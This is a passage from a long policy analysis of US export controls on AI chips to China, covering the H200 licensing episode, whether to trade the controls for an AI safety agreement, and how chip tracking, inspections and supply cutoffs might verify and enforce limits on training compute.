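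When the newsletter Pekingnology asked Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, whether a fear of falling behind shapes China's collective memory, he said the concern "certainly exists". He added that earlier industrial revolutions reached China late, but that in AI it is in the leading group and has a responsibility to explore the way forward. Neither the fear of falling behind nor this sense of responsibility makes a freeze attractive.

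Chinese responses to American proposals for a slowdown have been cool. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Beijing had dismissed the industry's slowdown proposal as fearmongering. The remark about the listing suggests a suspicion of commercial motives, which a call to stop from any leading company or country would invite even without chip controls.

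### What happened when Washington loosened the controls

If the controls turned China away from American chips, lifting them should bring some of the business back. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but this was a poor test because the H20 was a weakened product and Lutnick's remarks about addiction helped make the offer unappealing. The H200 was much more attractive. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory, and no Chinese chip matches it for training.

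Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow the sales, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing licence applications case by case. The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Stan reports that each could buy up to 75,000 chips. Beijing let in far fewer chips, according to figures in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

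| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Most that Washington's licences allowed | About 750,000, for ten companies |
| Chinese approvals reported in January 2026 | 400,000, for three companies |
| Total Chinese approvals expected in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Deliveries to the mainland by early November | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies, plus small indirect shipments |
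| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |

The January approvals did not lead to purchases for months. In April, Lutnick said that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. The terms were partly responsible. AI Central reports that Washington required the chips to stay inside China while Beijing told companies to confine Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad, so a buyer could not meet both requirements. Washington also routed the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, through the United States and charged a 25% tariff there. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries by August, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

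Chinese companies still want American chips. By the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that the export rules permit. At list price, those orders come to over $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips all year. The orders fit the prediction in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The paper bases this prediction partly on the unstable and poorly documented software for Chinese chips.

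By holding the chips back, the government was giving up a lot of computing power. If 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, they amount to nearly a third of all China's AI compute at the end of 2025. They also exceed Huawei's likely output for 2026, which is equivalent to between 150,000 and 400,000 H200s if one B300 does the work of about two and a half H200s. But the 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, enough to buy about 70,000 chips at the H100's launch price of $34,000. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

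On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import block is one likely cause, but American politics had also turned against the sales. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had resigned the week before, and the Commerce Department had filed its rule on rented computing power the day before Kress's statement.

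Three days later, Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as the Chinese tried to build their own chip industry. According to AsiaOne, he thought they were "probably many years behind" in that effort. He is probably right about the reason, but "orders" is misleading because Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government would let them import.

### Lasting damage or an older aim

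Beijing's refusal has two main explanations. Chinese officials may have learned from the controls that Washington can stop the supply at any time, and a licence cannot undo that. Or China may have wanted to replace American chips all along and would have restricted them once it had substitutes, even without the controls. If the second explanation is right, critics have less reason to hope that lifting the controls would improve relations, and the controls are less to blame for China's self-reliance.

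China's behaviour before 2025 supports the first explanation. The State Council set its goal of AI leadership in 2017, yet Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's best chips until October 2022, and then bought the versions made for the Chinese market. Regulators began their campaign against Nvidia purchases only in the summer of 2025, after the US had stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again. But Huawei had much less to offer in 2022, so a government that planned to switch suppliers regardless of US policy would also have waited for a usable substitute.

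Comparing the H200 with other products could help separate the effect of US export controls from that of China's drive for self-reliance. If Chinese regulators push out foreign goods as soon as a Chinese version is good enough, even goods the United States has never restricted, self-reliance explains most of what happened to the H200. If they mainly target goods that the United States has cut off or threatened to cut off, the controls explain more.

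In July Chinese officials told companies that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training but should put Chinese processors first for inference, the work of running finished models. The government was allowing imports for the job that Chinese chips do worst and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. That looks like industrial policy. If it is, the quota should shrink as China makes more memory, even if American supply becomes dependable. A government that mainly feared another cut-off would instead allow more imports as it grew more confident in the supply.

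Loosening the controls did not soften Chinese objections either. Xi's warning about national security came six months after the licensing change, and in August China Daily still described American limits on chips, chipmaking and cloud computing as a "three-pronged containment strategy". The H200 licences had eased only some of the limits on chips. Beliefs formed over years may be slow to change, or the concession may have been too small to show whether they would.

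China wanted its own chips before the controls, but the controls and Washington's reversals probably made that aim urgent enough for planners to overrule companies that would rather buy from Nvidia. If the United States promised steady supply for several years, with a penalty for breaking the promise, China's response would show how much of its refusal to buy Nvidia chips comes from fear of another cut-off. The H200 licences were a weak substitute for such a promise because Washington could refuse the next application.

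## Whether to trade chip controls for an agreement or keep them out of the talks

If chip export controls give the United States leverage over China, American officials have to decide how to use it. They could keep the controls until China accepts limits on AI, offer to loosen them now, or refuse to discuss them in talks about AI safety. Some analysts doubt that the controls would help much in a negotiation. The United States has already given up some of them in exchange for minerals and money.

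### Holding the controls until China agrees

Some people who work on export controls compare them to weapons, which a country gives up as part of an arms control treaty, not before. They argue that China would join a pause in AI development only if it were otherwise losing the race, and that giving Chinese developers equal compute first would remove their government's reason to agree. They also say that the diplomatic damage from the controls is already done, so lifting them would give up the US advantage without restoring China's trust.

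They are right about the order, since a concession already made cannot be offered in exchange for something later. Their point about trust is weaker. Lifting a hostile measure rarely restores all the trust it destroyed, but it usually restores some, as share prices partly recovered after Trump withdrew some of his April 2025 tariffs. The United States also keeps adding to the diplomatic damage with new rules, such as the November 2026 rule.

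A bigger difficulty is that Washington has shown little interest in the agreement this leverage is supposed to secure. Neither Biden nor Trump imposed chip controls to obtain a pause. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may be right about China, but the US cannot use its leverage to get a joint pause if it has ruled out pausing.

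In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, proposes instead to keep export controls off the agenda and tighten them until the US lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Beijing would then accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on American AI, without getting any extra chips. He also expects Beijing to keep its word for fear that the United States would detect a breach and retaliate.

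McGuire's own account of arms control counts against this plan. He says Beijing has long refused substantive arms control with Washington, and that Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States throughout that time, but being behind did not make it negotiate. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studies AI talks, thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity so that it won't have to negotiate from behind, and he considers this the stronger parallel to AI.

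McGuire could reply that a small nuclear arsenal was enough to protect China, whereas a large American lead in AI would be a threat it could not ignore. But then the plan works only if the lead frightens Beijing, and a frightened government might turn to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, raises a related objection to Anthropic's similar proposal. Domino Theory quotes him complaining that the company does not explain why deeper cooperation on safety would survive "sharper competitive denial".

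### Selling the controls while they are worth something

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in a January 2023 *Washington Post* essay. He thought they could plausibly keep frontier AI out of China and give the United States a big lead. By May 2026 he had decided the controls had failed. He told The Wire China that Chinese developers were only six months behind.

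A book tour of China also changed Mallaby's mind about whether a deal was possible. Friends who had worked on the controls under Biden had led him to expect little Chinese interest in AI safety. But in about 30 conversations over eight days, people raised the subject before he did. His Chinese translator warned him not to read too much into this, saying the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development. Mallaby accepts that his evidence is thin and says only that it would be a mistake not to try for a deal.

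Mallaby would not lift the controls unilaterally. But if China wanted looser controls in exchange for a safety agreement, he says, "that would be a trade worth considering". Under his proposed agreement, each government would review AI models before their release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and developers could no longer publish the parameters of the most powerful models. Mallaby and the export-control specialists would both relax the controls only as part of a deal. They differ mainly on how much the United States would lose by doing so.

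China might make concessions to have the chip controls removed even if they have failed, because controls that do little for American security could still do Chinese companies a lot of harm. Mallaby says that Beijing could hardly see them as anything but "an act of aggression". But Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed, so the United States shouldn't assume that China would concede much for access to chips. China's leaders would probably concede more for chipmaking equipment, which would help the country make its own chips.

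The controls may also lose value over time. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons: smugglers move chips through other countries, developers get more out of each chip by improving their algorithms, and countries increasingly compete over how widely people use AI, which often takes only small models. Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to add controls, including checks on who rents computing power and limits on what they can do with a model. It does not discuss trading chip controls for a safety agreement.

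If Chatham House is right, an American government that wants a safety agreement should trade away the controls soon. But according to Mallaby, McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as models need more computing power, which is a reason to wait. Epoch AI's forecasts of Chinese chip production support McGuire's view for the next few years and Chatham House's after that, once memory is less scarce. The United States could probably get the most in exchange for the controls before then.

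### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

Several American specialists oppose trading chip controls for an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that neither government should make concessions in the AI dialogue in return for action by the other. They propose that technical experts meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, while other officials deal with export controls elsewhere. They oppose letting China have more powerful chips in return for restraining its open-source models. Likewise, they say Washington should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also says the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024.

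In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would take precautions in its own interest, whatever the other did, and the two would share some of what they learned. For example, he thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The talks would not require trust. If Chinese officials said they were testing for some danger, the Americans could not take their word for it, but by asking detailed questions they could soon tell whether the officials had thought about it seriously.

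Sheehan opposes offering China concessions in exchange for safety measures because the problem keeps changing and a government that acts only as a favour will make a half-hearted effort. This argument is convincing for work that outsiders cannot easily judge. A laboratory that sees no point in a safety test can run it badly and still report it as done. The argument is weaker for limits that inspectors can measure. A government that resents a ceiling on training compute can still stay under it, and a concession might persuade it to do so. Sheehan thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and accepts that parallel action by the two countries may not be enough.

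Keeping chip controls out of the talks seems to work for declarations. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, so in 2024 their officials only had to negotiate when and how to say so. The military AI principle of November 2026 looks similar. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the principle had "nothing to do with competition". It also reports that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200.

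But the United States cannot keep chip controls separate from AI talks on its own. Chinese envoys brought up the controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, and Kimmel recalls that China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that the government restrict chips while research organisations such as METR and Concordia AI build relationships with Chinese experts. It admits that the controls would still hinder cooperation to some extent.

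That arrangement suits unofficial dialogues better than the official one. The administration put Bessent in charge of its side of the AI dialogue. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department said that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule. Chinese officials can hardly be expected to separate his role in the talks from his department's role in the rule.

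Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks, where the two governments already discuss them. Even if the controls are kept out of the safety talks, trade negotiators can still trade them away. In 2025 they traded some of them for rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic goods.

### What the controls bought in 2025

The United States used to change its export controls when a threat changed and did not bargain over them, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. During the 2025 trade war, the United States and China used export controls to pressure each other.

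| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April | Raises tariffs sharply; stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences to export several rare earths |
| May | Restricts chip-design software, aircraft parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics | Stops rare-earth exports entirely after new US guidance on Huawei's AI chips |
| June and July | Lifts the May restrictions, then says it will license the H20 again | Starts approving rare-earth exports again |
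| September and October | Extends its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their subsidiaries | Announces controls on foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths |
| November | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year and cuts some tariffs | Suspends the October controls for a year and promises to buy soybeans |

The June exchange was explicitly conditional. Fortune (2025) reports that Lutnick said the United States would lift its latest restrictions only once rare earths were flowing. China's Commerce Ministry similarly said that it would approve eligible exports and that "in turn" Washington would lift restrictive measures, according to a separate report by Fortune (2025). Beijing will therefore bargain over technology controls, and can do so within weeks when it wants something and the terms are clear.

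It is less certain that the H20 was part of the original bargain. Lutnick told Reuters in July that "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", The Sun Malaysia reported, and Bessent called the controls on Nvidia a "negotiating chip", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia and AMD to resume AI Chip sales to China*. But the announcement that sales would resume came days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, met Trump, and the company had expected the ban to cost it $15 billion in revenue. If officials had given way to Nvidia, they would have had good reason to present the decision as a trade with China.

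In August the administration also charged for the licences, taking 15% of what Nvidia and its rival AMD earned from these chips in China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the arrangement signalled to China that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee" (quoted in Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the November deal gives the fullest list of what Washington received. China agreed to buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year and at least 25 million in each of the next three years. It promised to stop shipping North America certain chemicals used to make fentanyl, drop its retaliatory tariffs and end its investigations of American chip companies. It would also let the chipmaker Nexperia's factories in China resume exports. The list contains no Chinese commitment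 on AI risk, such as a safety test or a hotline for reporting accidents.

Much of this only reversed what the two governments had done to each other since March, but the United States gained more in some areas. The White House said that new licences would in effect remove the controls China had imposed since 2023 on gallium, germanium and other minerals. But China kept its ban on selling such materials to the US military, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms.

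### China's leverage and the trade truce

Having allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets, the United States could not offer them again for a safety commitment without first withdrawing the licences, and China could then hold back the magnets again. The truce also limited what the United States could threaten. CSIS says that Washington implicitly agreed in June to hold back new export controls, and after the autumn deal in effect paused every such measure that might affect China. Threatening tighter controls to press Beijing on AI risk would therefore have put the supply of rare earths at risk.

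That constraint had loosened by November 2026. Eight days after the United States filed its rule on rented computing power, China extended its suspension of the controls on gallium and germanium. Washington could evidently tighten the chip rules without immediately losing access to the minerals. But the extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, and China may be waiting to see what Trump offers when he meets Xi again in mid-December. The United States also hasn't yet traded some of its controls, including those on Nvidia's most advanced chips and on equipment for making them.

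Threatening to use a control can weaken it permanently. When the United States cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese companies that make such software. Washington lifted the restriction a few weeks later in return for rare earths, but CSIS found that Beijing's sense of urgency did not fade. The same threat will probably have less effect on China next time.

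China also has considerable leverage. It supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, and Gordon notes that other countries may need years to replace that supply. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan, a US ally that processes some of these metals for American manufacturers. CSIS reports that Japan's imports of rare earths from China fell by 78% over the first two months. If Washington threatened to tighten chip controls unless China accepted limits on AI, Beijing could respond by threatening the supply of rare earths to American carmakers and arms manufacturers. China can also make a US concession on chips worthless by refusing to let the chips in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) predicts that it will keep this power.

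This leverage could also make an agreement easier to keep. Under Aschenbrenner's late offer, China would be unable to punish the United States for breaking its word. If the two countries made a deal while American industry still depended on Chinese minerals, Beijing could retaliate, so it would have more reason to believe an American promise.

### What a credible offer would need

If an American government offered looser chip controls in exchange for action on AI risk, it would need to tell Chinese officials exactly what it wanted. In June 2025 Washington asked for shipments of rare earths, which American manufacturers could confirm by whether their magnets arrived. "Taking AI safety seriously" is too vague to check in this way. A workable demand would be one that both governments could check, such as publishing the results of agreed safety tests before each major release, and it would come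 with a list of the controls that Washington would loosen in return.

Mallaby comes closest to specifying what the United States should ask for in exchange for easing chip controls, but China would find his request on open-weight models hard to accept. Its AI companies depend on these models to win users at home and abroad, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure on them as an attempt to hold its industry back. China would be more likely to accept a smaller request, though that would also justify a smaller concession from the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology says that Washington has yet to settle what it ultimately wants the controls to achieve. Until it does, American negotiators cannot know how far they can ease the controls in a deal.

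US negotiators would also need the authority to relax the controls, and US law gives them some room to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the bureau make changes of this kind without first consulting the public. The act reserves export controls for national security and foreign policy, so officials could defend trading them for an AI safety agreement more easily than for soybean purchases.

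Politics is the harder part, because a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether a promise from Treasury Secretary Bessent would bind Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Before the November rule, Bessent complained publicly that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible chip smuggling, but the Commerce Department had refused. Asked about the dispute, Trump said, "They both are acceptable but they are different views". Treasury helped write the rule, but it leaves Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). Congress might also overrule both secretaries, since a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026. If Congress wrote the chip limits into law, the president might no longer be able to lift them, although a concession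 that Congress approved would be more believable than one from the president alone.

The United States would also need a way to restore the controls if China broke the agreement. It cannot recall chips already delivered, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the conditions on H200 licences are hard to enforce once the chips are in China. But it could deliver chips gradually. For example, it could promise 600,000 chips in twelve quarterly batches of 50,000, each conditional on China keeping the agreement. If China cheated after a year, it would keep 200,000 chips and lose the other 400,000. After eleven batches, however, it would have only 50,000 left to lose, so the supply would have to continue for as long as the agreement's limits did.

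Short suspensions, like those both governments extended in November 2026, make it easy to restore a control. They are also a poor reward, because no company can plan a data centre around permission that may run out in two months. A long-term licence with stated grounds for cancellation would give Chinese buyers more certainty, and Washington could still cancel it as a penalty.

Renting out computing power would be the easiest concession to withdraw. Silicon Ranch suggests that the United States could stop all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad access to data centres outside the country, with checks for dangerous uses. If China broke the deal, Washington could order the operators to cut off Chinese companies. The November rule restricts such rentals, but Washington could also use the rule's licences to grant and withdraw access. Beijing would probably value this offer least,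 because it would deepen China's dependence on American suppliers. Beijing would value chipmaking equipment far more, but the United States could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned from using it.

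## Whether chip controls help verify and enforce an agreement

Even if the United States won good terms in exchange for its chip controls, each side would still have to trust the other to keep the agreement. Many defenders of the controls think US control of the chip supply would help most here, because Washington could check whether China was observing a limit on AI development and punish it if it was not.

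The argument that chip controls would help verify and enforce an agreement starts from the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, lists what inspectors would need to know: where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes the site hard to hide. Each government could declare its data centres, and the other could check the list against satellite images, power use, sales records and its inspectors' counts. If a country broke the agreed limit, suppliers would stop selling it chips.

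Only the last step requires a supplier that can refuse to sell. The earlier steps require good records of the chips inside China, which a ban on sales does not produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, even notes that strong chip controls and good cybersecurity might make cooperation unnecessary if together they preserved the US lead.

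### What inspectors would need to see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for MIRI. The treaty would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse.

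Each country would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would also give a joint technical body a register of those chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden group of that size would be a poor way to break the ban.

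Larger hidden groups of chips are more worrying. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of training compute in 12 days and 10,000 would reach it in just over a day, although the resulting model would be well short of the frontier. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

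Inspectors would also have to look for smaller groups of chips every year. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so after three years a hidden data centre could do the same work with one twenty-seventh of the chips. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. Governments could not tell from chip records whether researchers were obeying that ban, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

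The draft would also end much of the current US policy on chip exports. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while countries outside the agreement could not. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. China would accept inspectors and a ceiling on training, and in return its companies could buy chips. The United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. Their plan depends on a concentrated chip industry but not on keeping chips from China.

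Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check the use of thousands of chips over several months. Security features inside the chips could log their work, devices on the cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could compare power use with the work the operator declared. The other three methods, which could start soon, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. How well these three work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical methods until engineers solve a long list of problems.

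Both governments would also worry about exposing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a data centre send the other side short codes that can later confirm what data and programs it used, without revealing them. The owner of the first centre would then take the real data to a second one on neutral ground, with hardware both sides had inspected. The codes would prove that the data was genuine, software would check it against the rules, and both governments would see only the result.

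Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States can already verify some exchanges of knowledge about AI risks, if they accept that the other side may misuse what it learns.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring a simpler check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. The act could require exporters to track chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

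The signal method can use the speed of light to limit how far a chip could be from a trusted server. If the chip answers a message within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not answer that fast to a server in Singapore, roughly 4,500 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

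The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, and lets the department choose the method. Rehman (2026) points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. A company that can predict the date of an audit can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

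On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding this and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three bills. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment.

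| Proposal | What it would check | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Where chips are and how much training they do | A register of its chips, American inspectors, and a ban on some research |
| Baker and colleagues | Which models, data and programs a data centre used | Monitoring devices in its data centres, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers |
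| Harack and colleagues | Whether computations followed agreed rules | Inspection of its hardware, and trust in a neutral data centre with its secret data |
| Chip Security Act | Whether exported American chips have gone astray | No formal consent, but buyers must accept whichever check Washington chooses |

The act does not require Beijing's cooperation, so Washington can introduce it quickly, but for the same reason it would be a weak basis for an agreement. Washington could tell whether a chip was where it should be, but not whether it was training a forbidden model. The act would also not cover Huawei's chips or any of the chips that American companies use at home.

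### How much compute a cutoff would reach

A cutoff stops deliveries but leaves China with the chips it already has. Its effect therefore depends on the existing stock, on imports and on what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI's middle estimates imply that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppose that an agreement let it import another 750,000 a year, the number of H200s that Washington licensed in 2026, and that no chips wore out. After n years, the share of its compute that China would lose through a cutoff is:

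n × imports / (stock + n × (imports + domestic output))

Huawei will probably make the equivalent of 150,000 to 400,000 of these chips in 2026. The first two rows of the table use that range, and the others show what would happen if Chinese output grew.

| Chinese output per year | Share of new chips a cutoff would stop | Share of total compute missing after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 83% | 39% |
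| 400,000 | 65% | 35% |
| 1.5 million | 33% | 23% |
| 3 million | 20% | 16% |

At today's output, a cutoff would punish China severely but slowly. With Chinese chip output at 400,000 a year, China would have only about 15% less compute after six months than it would have had without the cutoff. The threat of a cutoff may deter a government that plans for the next decade, but it would do little to deter one that expected a few months of secret work to bring a decisive advantage, which is the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner fears.

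The threat of a cutoff would weaken as China made more chips. If Huawei doubled its output every year from 400,000 chips, it would pass 3 million in three years, and a cutoff would then do less than half as much damage. Epoch AI expects scarce memory to hold back Chinese production for most of the decade, so this growth may come later. But Harack and colleagues' verification system, which inspectors would need to detect violations reliably, could take until about 2030 to build, and by then a cutoff might no longer be much of a punishment.

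Export controls on finished chips can bring that date closer, while controls on the tools to make them can push it back. The United States would keep the threat strong for longest if it sold China plenty of chips and withheld the tools. Lutnick described a similar policy as getting Chinese developers "addicted", and Beijing responded by telling companies not to buy the chips.

The United States also has less supply to cut off than the example assumes. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and the AI Overwatch Act would rule out better chips for at least a year and a half. If China already cannot buy advanced chips, it does not lose them by breaking an agreement, so Washington would have to allow sales before it could use supply as a punishment.

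Controlling maintenance of chipmaking machines may give the United States more lasting leverage. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. Washington could withdraw that permission after a violation. Losing servicing would hurt China's own chip production, which a ban on finished chips cannot do. But this risk gives Chinese planners another reason to replace foreign machines.

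### Missing chips and released models

Nobody knows how many American chips are in China. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled computing power differ by the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s. One per cent of that difference would be enough to break the draft treaty's training ban in under a day.

Smuggling remains a problem. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that federal investigators are looking into rerouted chips and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

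The controls reduce the number of chips in China, but they also give buyers a reason to hide the ones they get. A legal sale leaves a record of the buyer and the address. To compile an accurate register of chips, Beijing would have to list those that Chinese companies obtained in violation of US law, and it would probably want a promise that the United States would not punish the companies. Location checks on new exports would not find the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

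Rented computing power is easier to control, since the operator of a foreign data centre can cut off a customer the same day. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict rentals further than the November 2026 rule does. As with chip sales, Washington can use a cutoff as punishment only if it allows some rentals.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for chip controls, because they can spread without new chips. Restricting chips can delay the next large model, but it offers little control over models that are already public. Chatham House's complaint that AI has outgrown a policy centred on hardware is most convincing here. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall a released model, so they would limit further training of older models to 10²³ operations. Yet 16 H100s, the most that their draft leaves unmonitored, could do that much in about ten weeks.

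### Who would check the United States

An American cutoff of chip exports can punish only China for breaking an agreement, yet the United States has most of the chips that could be used to exceed a joint limit. To verify American compliance, Chinese officials would need to see inside data centres in the United States, and neither export controls nor the Chip Security Act would help them do so.

If China found that the United States had violated an agreement, it could stop selling rare earths or resume its own AI development. Stopping rare earth sales might not interrupt a training run, and the threat will weaken as other countries open mines and refineries. The threat to resume development is weaker the fewer chips China has. Export controls thus give China more reason to keep an agreement but make it less able to hold the United States to one.

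In the small model, when the United States saw a 10% chance that China would cheat, the most Chinese distrust a deal could survive fell by 11 points. A cutoff that removed this fear would restore those 11 points, but it would make a deal less likely overall if it raised Chinese distrust by more than that. This is a serious risk with any tool that could switch off chips inside China, because an American government could break the agreement and switch off the chips on the same day.

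In July 2025, two months after American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chip could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features, but Chinese engineers would struggle to confirm this. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and that the techniques that might reveal it would destroy the chip.

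None of the evidence shows that the H20 had a hidden switch, but American policy has since made tracking more likely. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected in July to the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill. If tracking drives Chinese companies to Huawei, American inspectors will be able to follow a smaller share of China's chips.

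### Whether shared control would solve this

Supporters of verification reply that neither country has to own the tools. This is convincing for inspections. Harack and colleagues prefer to put monitoring devices outside the AI chip, partly because older and less secretive factories can make them. Engineers from both countries could watch the devices being made or test them afterwards. The first devices might take only several months of concentrated work, although nobody yet knows how hard installing them in large numbers would be.

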